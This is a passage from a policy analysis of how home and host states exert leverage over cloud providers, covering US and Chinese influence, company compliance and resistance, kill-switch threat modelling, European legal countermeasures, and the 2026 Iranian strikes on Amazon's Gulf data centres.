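This reading is sensible, but the test does not rule out other explanations. A country that fears China is also easier for Washington to persuade, so American pressure could produce the same pattern. The pattern could also arise if providers avoid building in countries where their own government has enemies. The trade figures may reflect some state influence too, as the researchers acknowledge, because governments design trade agreements partly to help their technology companies.

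The statistics are fragile too. The preferred model treats the 316 zones as independent, but Amazon's three zones in one city usually reflect a single decision. A standard check compares the model's unexplained variation with the number of countries minus the number of estimated coefficients. The two should be about equal, but here they are 110 and 32. The usual correction would multiply the standard errors by the square root of 110/32, or about 1.9, and none of the four factors would then be statistically significant. The model with a separate effect for each country allows for the problem directly, and its coefficients aren't significant either. Lehdonvirta and colleagues set that model aside because 37 countries are too few for it and its assumptions fail. The coefficients for imports, cooperation and conflict keep the same direction throughout, which makes the results useful evidence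 about direction, though weak evidence about size.

A study of one date also can't show which came first, or whether a change in policy led to a change in cloud providers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues doubted that the choice of year mattered much, because data centres take years to build. But their examples of trade's influence were Malaysia and Thailand, where every zone was Chinese in October 2023. Amazon opened regions in Malaysia in August 2024 and Thailand in January 2025. In small markets, one company's decision can change the balance between American and Chinese providers within months. The data also predate the American exports programme, Pax Silica and the large Gulf agreements, so they can't show whether a more determined American effort would succeed.

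### The case for relying on American technology

The State Department argues that countries lose more than they gain by trying to do without American providers. In February 2026 Reuters reported on an internal cable, signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, that told diplomats to lobby against foreign data sovereignty laws. The cable said such laws disrupt the flow of data, raise costs and security risks, limit AI and cloud services, and make censorship easier. The same month Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, described India's entry as a rejection of "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

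The economic part of this case is fairly strong. A national cloud spreads the cost of engineers, security and software over far fewer customers than Amazon does, and a country that waits for its own accelerators may wait a decade. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, urges Commerce to present the programme as an open, competitive alternative to AI sovereignty. She also advises officials to talk about economic and security benefits instead of values, which suggests that even supporters doubt foreign buyers choose a cloud for its democratic credentials.

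The cable's argument about censorship is weaker. It applies to some governments that want data at home so that their police can read it, but it doesn't address a German ministry's worry about American warrants. The cable also seems to treat two policies as one. An American company can still store data under a law that requires it to stay in the country, but not under a law that excludes foreign-controlled providers.

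Critics mainly object that American technology creates the same kind of dependency that Helberg criticised. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026 to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). On that day no European customer could use Anthropic's Fable 5, because the American order of 12 June against foreign access was still in force. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, adds that a divided Europe is easier for Washington to manage, and that Europe's lack of a joint chip policy weakens its bargaining position.

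American officials could reply that the order lasted 18 days, and that a country that chose Chinese technology would depend on a government with fewer legal limits. This is a good reason to prefer American providers to Chinese ones, but it does little to show that a country shouldn't keep a second supplier.

### Whether any government has changed its behaviour

The best evidence of influence is G42's decision to drop Chinese hardware, because its chief executive attributed the decision to the need to choose a side. However, the decision covered only one company. In 2021 the United States wanted the UAE to remove Huawei from its mobile networks as a condition of buying F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended the talks that December, citing restrictions on its sovereignty among other reasons, and kept Huawei. The United States achieved more by offering advanced chips than it had by offering fighter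 jets, perhaps because it asked for less and the UAE wanted the chips more.

Malaysia's case is less clear. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and the next day her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had warned companies about those chips the week before. The timing suggests that American pressure led to the withdrawal, but if so, the pressure came from a threat of penalties rather than any offer.

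Diplomatic signatures are weaker evidence, because governments that sign a statement in favour of growth over strict AI regulation may already have held that view, and signing doesn't oblige them to repeal anything. India has signed the main Pax Silica declaration and the one in San Francisco, but according to an analysis in Just Security, unpredictable American export policy is making India hedge against relying heavily on American technology. A country can take the chips and the diplomatic benefits while building up alternatives.

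China has had no more success. The Philippines accepted the Alibaba data centre in Manila, but in 2023 it gave American forces access to four more of its military bases. One commercial data centre was unlikely to outweigh the country's territorial dispute with China. A larger presence might, but no government is known to have changed its foreign policy because a Chinese or American company ran its computers.

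## When companies comply, resist or act on their own

A home state relies on the provider's staff to retrieve data from a foreign data centre or to cut off a customer. Providers have usually obeyed formal orders. They have also gone further than an order required, fought some orders in court, and cut off customers when no government had asked.

Gjesvik argues that a state's ability to use a company's network depends on which has more power over the other, whether their interests and values coincide, how the network is built, and whether people accept the state's authority as legitimate. When their interests coincide, the state may not need to give orders. When they don't, the company weighs what it would lose by complying against what it would lose by leaving the market.

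### What makes a provider obey

Under sanctions law, a company that keeps serving a customer it should have dropped can face criminal charges, while one that drops a customer it could have kept usually risks only a lawsuit for breach of contract. Cautious lawyers therefore tend to advise cutting off more than the law requires. In the case of the International Criminal Court, American sanctions had a wider effect than the government had ordered. heise online's *Criminal Court*, citing the Associated Press, reported that suppliers restricted their work for the court because they feared the American authorities would target them.

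A provider's own government can also put pressure on it without threatening prosecution, by granting or delaying licences it needs. American operators currently need no licence to bring advanced chips into Malaysia for most customers, but the Commerce Department could start requiring one.

Government contracts give the state less leverage over cloud providers than they appear to. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. If one company won all of it, it would receive about $1.6 billion a year, around 1% of what Microsoft earns abroad. However, contracts also bring security clearances and later orders, and companies have reason to think political favour affects who wins them. When Microsoft won an earlier $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2019, Amazon sued, arguing that it had lost because of President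 Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, before a court had decided whether that was true.

### What a provider can lose abroad

The strongest reason to resist is foreign revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2025 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 17% in the Asia-Pacific region. Amazon's *Segment Information* lists revenue of $45.9 billion from Germany and $43.2 billion from Britain. The Microsoft figures in the table come from *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* on the financial data site Stock Analysis.

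| Company | Period | Total revenue | Revenue outside the US | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | $402.8 billion | $208.6 billion | 52% |
| Amazon | 2025 | $716.9 billion | $227.3 billion | 32% |
| Microsoft | Year to September 2025 | $293.8 billion | $143.1 billion | 49% |

Together the three companies earned about $579 billion abroad, 41% of their revenue. Microsoft (2026) has since reported revenue of $331.8 billion for the year to June 2026, including about $162 billion from abroad if the foreign share stayed the same. The three-company total includes Google's advertising and Amazon's online shops, so it overstates how much foreign revenue depends on cloud computing. But a government angry about a cloud cut-off could retaliate against those businesses too.

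The companies have a smaller share of their property abroad than of their sales. According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026), $66.5 billion of its $261.8 billion in long-lived assets, such as data centres and offices, was outside the United States at the end of 2025. That is 25% of these assets, while 52% of its revenue came from abroad. Losing foreign customers could therefore hurt Alphabet more than having foreign governments seize its buildings.

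Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, made the commercial argument to MPs in February 2026. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, told him the American government had "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else". Milward answered that if Microsoft started willingly cutting off customers, "we would not have a business for very long". This is a good argument about what Microsoft would do willingly, but Maynard was worried that the American government would order it to cut customers off. Foreign revenue gives a company a reason to lobby and sue its own government, but doesn't entitle it to disobey an order.

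A company's reputation matters even before a government gives it an order. *Europe wants more than promises from American tech* (Lascano Tribin, 2026) cites a survey in which 63% of Germans trusted companies headquartered in Germany and 34% trusted those headquartered abroad. The survey comes from Edelman, a public-relations firm that employs Lascano Tribin and sells advice on this problem, but the gap is wide enough to worry an American company selling to German ministries.

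### Microsoft's promise to Europe

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means, including in court. Microsoft was responding to European customers' worries about what it called geopolitical and trade volatility, although no government had issued such an order. Its president, Brad Smith, told an Atlantic Council event in Brussels that an order of this kind was "exceedingly unlikely".

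To show it was serious, the company pointed to four lawsuits it had filed against the executive branch under President Obama, and to a Supreme Court victory in a case about immigrant employees' rights during President Trump's first term. It also credits its lawsuit over the emails in Dublin with securing the right to object under the CLOUD Act, although the same act confirmed the government's power to demand such emails.

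*One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported that the promise had become a binding term in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A board made up only of European nationals now oversees the company's European activities, and Microsoft has an agreement with Delos Cloud, a German provider, to keep services running in a crisis. These measures are untested, because no government has publicly ordered a suspension.

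The promise obliges Microsoft to contest an order in court, but not to disobey it. Chavez (2026) points out in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that a sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract. Microsoft would have to comply during the case unless a judge suspended the order, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days without a court ruling. The promise also refers to cloud operations in Europe, so it may well not cover sanctions on a single customer, which have been far more common. A private hospital has no such term in its contract unless Microsoft agrees to add one.

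The promise could still be useful. A lawsuit would force the government to state its legal grounds in public, and a temporary ruling in Microsoft's favour could give customers weeks or months to move their most important systems.

### The Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has cut off some services to a foreign military unit on its own initiative. In May 2025, after accusations from employees and activists, it said a review had found "no evidence" that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (eWeek, *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*). On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the military's intelligence unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services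 on 25 September.

There is no public sign that any government asked Microsoft to do this. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. He based the decision on the company's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Much of the storage was in the Netherlands, but the decision came from Microsoft's headquarters, not the Dutch authorities. It seems unlikely that Microsoft was serving its home state's foreign policy, since the United States was Israel's main arms supplier.

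The pressure came from journalists, employees and campaigners. Protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes a letter that the organisation and other rights groups had sent to Microsoft privately. Shareholders pushed less hard, and in December they rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks. The press reports probably mattered most, because they contained information the company said it could not get itself. To protect the customer's privacy, its investigators examined Microsoft's own business records rather than the stored files. The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands but not what the ministry stored there.

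The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the defence ministry still gets software, cloud services and AI translation from the company. It also notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, which the Guardian had identified as Amazon's. Microsoft is tightening its reviews of national security contracts and has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the report for omitting staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

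A company acting alone has much less power over a large customer than its home state does, because the customer can go to a rival. If the state orders a refusal, all of its providers must comply at once. Duffy, in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, attributes the force of the sanctions on Russia to this simultaneous refusal.

### Ukraine's data

In 2022 American providers helped Ukraine move its government data out of reach of Russian missiles, at the request of Ukraine's government rather than their own. Ukrainian law had required most state data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the law about a week before the invasion. On the day the invasion began, Ukraine's ambassador in London and an Amazon executive drew up a list of the records to save first, including the population and land registers. Amazon sent portable storage devices through Poland,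 and Ukrainian officials copied the data onto them.

Microsoft moved other government systems to its data centres across Europe. It valued its free technology and other aid to Ukraine at more than $500 million by April 2025, and Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel put the figure at more than $600 million a year later. The American government did not need to order the companies to help, because they and both governments wanted the same thing. The companies also gained an example to show other customers, and it is the best available argument for keeping a state's data abroad.

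Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly urged technology companies to leave Russia. The big American providers stopped taking new Russian customers in the same weeks, more than two years before the US government required part of that withdrawal.

### Starlink

The satellite internet service Starlink shows how much a provider can decide alone. It belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. On 26 February 2022 Fedorov asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals, and Musk replied within hours that the service was active in Ukraine. The Ukrainian army soon depended on it.

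SpaceX and Ukraine disagreed about where and how the Ukrainian army could use Starlink. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused and later said that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown over part of the front in September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had restricted Ukraine's ability to control drones with Starlink.

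Chavez observes that SpaceX needed no American order to set these limits. That seems right for the drones, but Crimea is less clear. Musk said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering service there without the government's approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had told him to. By his account, the American government could have had the service switched on but did not.

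Governments later became more involved in decisions about Starlink in Ukraine. The Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave American officials a contract to enforce. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access if it did not agree to a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report. In February 2026 SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian defence ministry, at its request, to block terminals that Russian troops were using.

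Cloud customers are somewhat better protected from a single executive's decisions. Ukraine had no comparable satellite service to switch to, but most cloud customers can choose among several large providers. A government can also enter a data centre on its own territory and question the staff, which Ukraine cannot do with satellites in orbit. Nobody controls Microsoft's or Alphabet's daily decisions about customers as personally as Musk controls SpaceX's.

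### Chinese companies and their state

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have sometimes resisted Beijing, although people often assume they do whatever it wants. The state can punish them severely.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free program that servers around the world use to record their activity. He followed normal practice and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The next month Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba said it had not realised how serious the flaw was and would improve its procedures. The suspension made it clear that the ministry expected early notice of flaws, which can be as useful for spying as for defence.

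Companies have also refused direct requests. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant and Tencent were declining to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In November 2020, after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech, the authorities halted Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. By September 2021 Ant was sharing data from its consumer credit service with the central bank. Penalties on this scale give managers a much stronger reason to cooperate than the data law's small fine for refusing a request.

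Evidence about ownership is harder to interpret. State funds have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, and ByteDance's came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. These subsidiaries mostly handle news, video and other online content, so the stakes are more relevant to censorship than to cloud computing. At Huawei, a trade union committee holds about 99% of the shares on behalf of employees. The researchers Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that this might amount to a kind of state ownership, because Chinese unions answer to an official national federation. Huawei disagrees and says the committee plays no part in running the business.

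There is little public evidence that the state uses these companies' foreign data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave the Chinese military customer data and helped it against American targets. Alibaba called this nonsense, and the newspaper could not verify the claims.

Chinese providers also have less foreign revenue to protect than American ones. Huawei earned about 29% of its revenue outside China in 2024, and Alibaba's international shopping business brought in about 13% of the group's revenue in the year to March 2025. An American provider can also sue its own government, and sometimes wins, whereas Alibaba can do little more than lobby in private.

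### The argument over a general cut-off

Europeans worry most that the US government could order American providers to stop serving a whole country, or all of Europe. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers this fear overblown. In his view, the June 2026 order was a hasty reaction to an alleged security flaw, made with the only legal tool available. He argues that the White House has "less self-destructive ways" to coerce its allies than making America's most profitable companies shut off their services.

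Tariffs are the obvious alternative to cutting off cloud services. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs to obtain Greenland, then backed down. A government can raise a tariff by a few percentage points, collect money from it and cancel it the next day. Cutting off a country's hospitals and banks would be much harder to reverse. Tech Policy Press's *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* calls a general cut-off unlikely and argues that even hinting at one could weaken American technology companies' position in Europe.

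Those who take the danger more seriously point to how quickly it could happen. Euronews (2026) reported that the June order confirmed European fears that Washington could cut off access to its best technology at a moment's notice. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee that questioned Milward, said the White House's preferred weapon was tariffs and asked who could say it wouldn't be cloud services in future.

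They also argue that the power is useful even if nobody exercises it. Chavez gives the example of MBaer, a Swiss bank that the US Treasury proposed to cut off from the American financial system in February 2026. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never had to finalise the measure.

Reiners partly agrees. He reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, asked in Washington for guarantees of future access to American chips and AI models but got none. Reiners thinks the American government wants its allies' loyalty while keeping the right to use its dominance when convenient. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether Washington is likely to use this power, and less about whether it wants to keep it.

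### A model of the threat

A simple model shows how an unlikely cut-off can still influence a country. Suppose a home state makes a demand that would cost the target country C to meet. A cut-off would cost the target L, and the target believes the home state would carry it out with probability p. If the target compares only the expected costs, it gives in when:

C < p × L

Carrying out a threat after the target refuses also harms the home state. Its companies lose the target's business and some customers elsewhere, and other governments may retaliate. H denotes the total harm. Since the demand has already failed, carrying out the threat makes sense only if the home state expects to gain more than H from having its later threats believed.

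**Numerical illustration (all figures invented).** A cut-off would cost the target $200 billion. The home state demands a trade concession that would cost the target $5 billion and be worth $5 billion to the home state. The target gives in if it thinks the probability of a cut-off is above 2.5% (5 ÷ 200). It therefore refuses at 2%, where the expected loss is $4 billion, but gives in at 5%, where the expected loss is $10 billion.

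Suppose the home state's providers make $6 billion a year in profit in the target country and $60 billion in other foreign countries. Actually cutting the country off would cost them the whole $6 billion a year, and another $6 billion a year if it frightened away a tenth of their business elsewhere. Punishing a refusal worth $5 billion would then cost $120 billion over ten years.

This is Reiners's argument in numbers, and it explains why a calculating government would not carry out the threat. But the threat still works, even if a cut-off seems unlikely and unwise, when the target thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that an angry or badly advised government will order one. The June order showed that officials could act within days, with little warning and at an American company's expense. A European government that raised its estimate from 2% to 5% as a result would now give in to a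 demand it would previously have refused. The same threat would not work for large demands. To obtain something that cost the target $50 billion, the home state would have to convince it that the probability was above 25%.

Repeating the threat of a cut-off weakens it. Suppose the home state makes the threat once a year, the target always sees a 5% chance that it will be carried out, and each threat drives away a fifth of the providers' remaining customers. Each threat then reduces both the loss a cut-off would cause and the providers' profit by a fifth.

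| Year | Loss from a cut-off | Expected loss at 5% | Target's response | Providers' profit lost that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 billion | $10.0 billion | Gives in | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | $160 billion | $8.0 billion | Gives in | $2.2 billion |
| 3 | $128 billion | $6.4 billion | Gives in | $2.9 billion |
| 4 | $102 billion | $5.1 billion | Gives in | $3.5 billion |
| 5 | $82 billion | $4.1 billion | Refuses | – |

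After four years the home state has gained $20 billion in concessions, and its companies have lost about $9.8 billion in profit. If the threats then stop but the customers don't come back, the companies lose another $3.5 billion every year, and their total losses pass $20 billion in the seventh year. Because the government gets its gains early and most of the companies' losses come later, a president who expects to leave office after four years might find the threats attractive even though they are bad for the country over a longer period.

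The model also suggests that a home state will choose targets it can cut off with little harm to itself. Threats against one official or one small bank are easy to believe because carrying them out does the home state almost no harm and can ruin the target, whereas cutting off a large ally does the home state a great deal of harm. This fits the American record, in which the targets have mostly been individuals, single organisations and countries that were already adversaries.

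Companies can change how much leverage a threatened cut-off gives their home state. If Microsoft's lawyers delayed a cut-off long enough for the target to protect half of what it stood to lose, L would fall to $100 billion, and a 5% threat would no longer be enough to extract a $5 billion concession. A home state can also give up some of its leverage to keep its customers. American officials have called their promise to continue supplying chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", so long as the country meets the security terms. Reiners recommends that Washington guarantee European access too.

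The least certain number is the share of customers who leave. Many governments say they want to leave. Duffy notes that the Dutch parliament passed eight motions in March 2025 to reduce the country's reliance on American technology companies, and that India's central bank has approved a pilot cloud service for financial firms. Yet Microsoft reported that revenue from Azure and its other cloud services grew 43% in the quarter to June 2026, more than a year after the prosecutor lost his email. That worldwide figure could include some losses in Europe, and large customers need years to move, but nothing so far resembles the loss of a fifth of the market. If customers leave this slowly, a home state could use the threat more often than the illustration suggests before the threat stopped working.

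## What the host country can do, and who prevails when orders conflict

The home state has to act through the company, but the host state can send police into the data centre, question the staff, cut the electricity and ban the company from doing business. These powers are very effective for stopping the machines but much less useful for keeping a service running when the provider wants to end it.

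### Police, permits and electricity

A host state's prosecutors can order the provider's local company to produce a customer's files, or get a warrant and search the site. Investigators usually prefer an order, because a search is more disruptive and difficult. When FBI agents took the servers from a Dallas data centre in 2009, about 50 businesses reportedly lost access to their email and data. A hyperscale site would be even harder to search, because the provider encrypts the disks and spreads each customer's data over many of them.

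Local employees are often the easiest people to pressure. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed an app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian stores. The companies' headquarters were out of Russia's reach, but The New York Times reported that officials had threatened to prosecute individual employees in the country.

The host also controls electricity. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, reports that a hyperscale site uses more than 10 megawatts, and that some use more than 200, as much as a medium-sized city. Diesel generators can usually replace the grid for only a few days without refuelling. Governments mostly use this control before construction. Singapore, for example, paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Governments can also require certain data to stay in the country, as China, Russia and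 Türkiye do, so that a provider has to build where local officials can reach the machines. Heyes warns that in a small market such a rule may drive the provider away.

Another government may also have some control over the electricity supply. Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, count 147 power plants in Southeast Asia that companies linked to China could influence. Owning a plant gives less control than running the data centre, because the owner still depends on the host's licences and usually on its grid. The concern is greater in the Philippines, where a Chinese state company owns 40% of the firm that operates the national grid.

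### Taking over a foreign company

In an emergency, a host country can go further and take the site. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns technology companies that a host government may requisition their facilities or restrict access to them during a conflict. The company could claim compensation under its contract or an investment treaty, but many treaties have exceptions for national security, and any money would arrive long after the event.

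European governments have recently taken control of foreign companies in other industries. In September 2022 Germany put its energy regulator in control of Rosneft's German subsidiaries, including their stake in a refinery that supplies Berlin. The refinery kept running because its workers and equipment were in Germany.

The Netherlands had less success with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over the company's main decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of its chips, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. A cloud region is more like Nexperia than like the refinery, since it can't work for long without software and engineers in other countries.

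Collins and Bronk describe a successful takeover from 1941, when the United States helped Bolivia nationalise an airline that Germans had founded. Over about nine months Bolivia bought out the German shareholders at market price and replaced the managers, and a Pan American subsidiary took over routes. The plan worked because another airline could fly the routes. A country that seized an American cloud region would need another provider, or very good engineers of its own, to run it.

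### What a seized data centre is worth

Suppose host-country officials occupy a cloud region with 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. Engineers at the provider's headquarters can cancel the local staff's log-ins within minutes. The disks are unreadable without keys, which the provider or its customers may keep elsewhere. Machines already running may continue for a while if nobody shuts them down, but without the control plane the officials can't administer them or move work away from a broken server.

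The chips would be more useful to the host than the cloud service. The host's engineers could erase the servers, install Linux and Nvidia's standard software, and build a simpler AI cluster for their own models. This would be much harder with the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves, because few outsiders know how to run them without the companies' own systems.

Spare parts are a slower problem. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused 72. As a yearly rate, that is:

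(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1%

A seized cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 900 in its first year if every fault permanently disabled a chip, but the real number would be lower because some chips work again after a restart. So a host could get several years of useful computing from a seized site, though hardly any of the service its hospitals and banks were paying for. The host may gain more from threatening seizure than from carrying it out, since the provider stands to lose buildings and equipment that cost billions.

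### Laws that forbid obedience

A blocking law makes it illegal for a company to obey certain foreign orders. France has had one since 1968. It forbids people to give foreign authorities commercial or technical information as evidence, except through channels such as treaties, and violations carry up to six months in prison. American judges have given the law little weight. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that it didn't prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. French prosecutions have been extremely rare, and in the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, the fine was €10,000. A company that faces large contempt fines in an American court will therefore normally obey that court and accept the slight risk of a small fine in France.

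A Canadian case shows that a host state can also use a provider's local presence to demand data held in other countries. In 2024 Canadian police ordered OVHcloud, a French provider with a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over customer information from servers in France, Britain and Australia. French officials warned the company that obeying the order directly would break the 1968 law. In September 2025 an Ontario judge told OVHcloud to comply anyway, and the company challenged the decision.

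The EU's Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies from complying with listed American sanctions. The list, as updated in 2018, covers measures against Cuba and Iran. That year Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that such a cancellation could be void if the company's motive was to comply with the sanctions, even if no American official had asked it to. But the court told the German courts to consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses.

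A German customer could use the same argument against an American provider's German subsidiary if the EU had listed the relevant sanctions. The statute doesn't bind the parent company in Seattle, whose engineers might be the ones to switch off the account. The US government is also defending its own laws. In late November 2026, EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* (2026) reported that the secretary of state had instructed diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about American access to data.

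### Fines and trade retaliation

A host with a large market can threaten a provider's income. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them. In June 2026 the European Commission took the view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services belonged in this group, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026). The Commission made that decision final on 8 December, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026).

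The act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Based on Amazon's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $72 billion, more than the company earned in Germany that year. But the act concerns competition, so it may help customers leave Amazon but doesn't forbid the company from obeying an American sanctions order.

The EU has a separate law for disputes with governments, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months. The Council, where the member states vote, then has about two months to decide whether coercion is taking place. A finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If talks fail, the Commission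 can impose tariffs, shut foreign companies out of public contracts, or restrict services, investment and intellectual property rights.

This is a serious threat to American cloud companies because it can directly affect their European sales. But the procedure could easily take half a year, and a hospital without its records can't wait that long. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (November 2026) identifies the vote on whether coercion exists as the weak point, because hesitant governments can stop the process there, before anyone proposes a countermeasure. It proposes letting the Commission make that finding and leaving the response to the member states.

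The definition would cover Washington cutting off Danish ministries to obtain Greenland, since that would clearly be an attempt to change a state's policy. It probably wouldn't cover the June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models, which had a security reason and demanded nothing from Europe. Sanctions on the International Criminal Court are a doubtful case, since the court is neither the EU nor a member state.

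### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

A data centre's location also determines who can bomb it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states. Drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, though some accounts date part of the damage to 2 March. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

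The strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region and one in its Bahrain region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fire suppression systems also caused water damage. Three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the ride and delivery service Careem reported disruption. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

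| Date in 2026 | Reported attack | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| 1–2 April | Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai | Press reports and a fire support the Bahrain claim; the UAE denied the one about Dubai |
| July | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran claimed to have destroyed the site; Amazon's status page did not confirm it |

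*Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times source for the April attack on Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, without naming the company. Ground News' *IRGC Claims New Strikes on Amazon Data Centers in Bahrain and Dubai* includes the Emirati denial among its headlines. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported the July claim, which called the strike retaliation for an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant.

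On 15 September Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones, which was more than the service was designed to survive. A customer who had followed the usual advice to spread data over several zones in one region could still have lost everything.

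Iran first explained the strikes by pointing to how the data centers were used. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an Iranian news agency's statement that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. By the end of March, Iran was giving nationality as a reason. The Revolutionary Guards, which carried out the strikes, listed 18 companies as targets and announced, "From now on, for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed." Quartz reported that they accused American technology companies of helping to find the Iranian leaders whom the United States and Israel had killed. Sixteen of the 18 companies were American. The other two were the Emirati AI company G42, which works closely with American firms, and an Emirati cybersecurity provider.

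The later claims were worded similarly. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quotes the Guards describing the April targets as "two American companies", and Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain* (2026) has a similar description from July.

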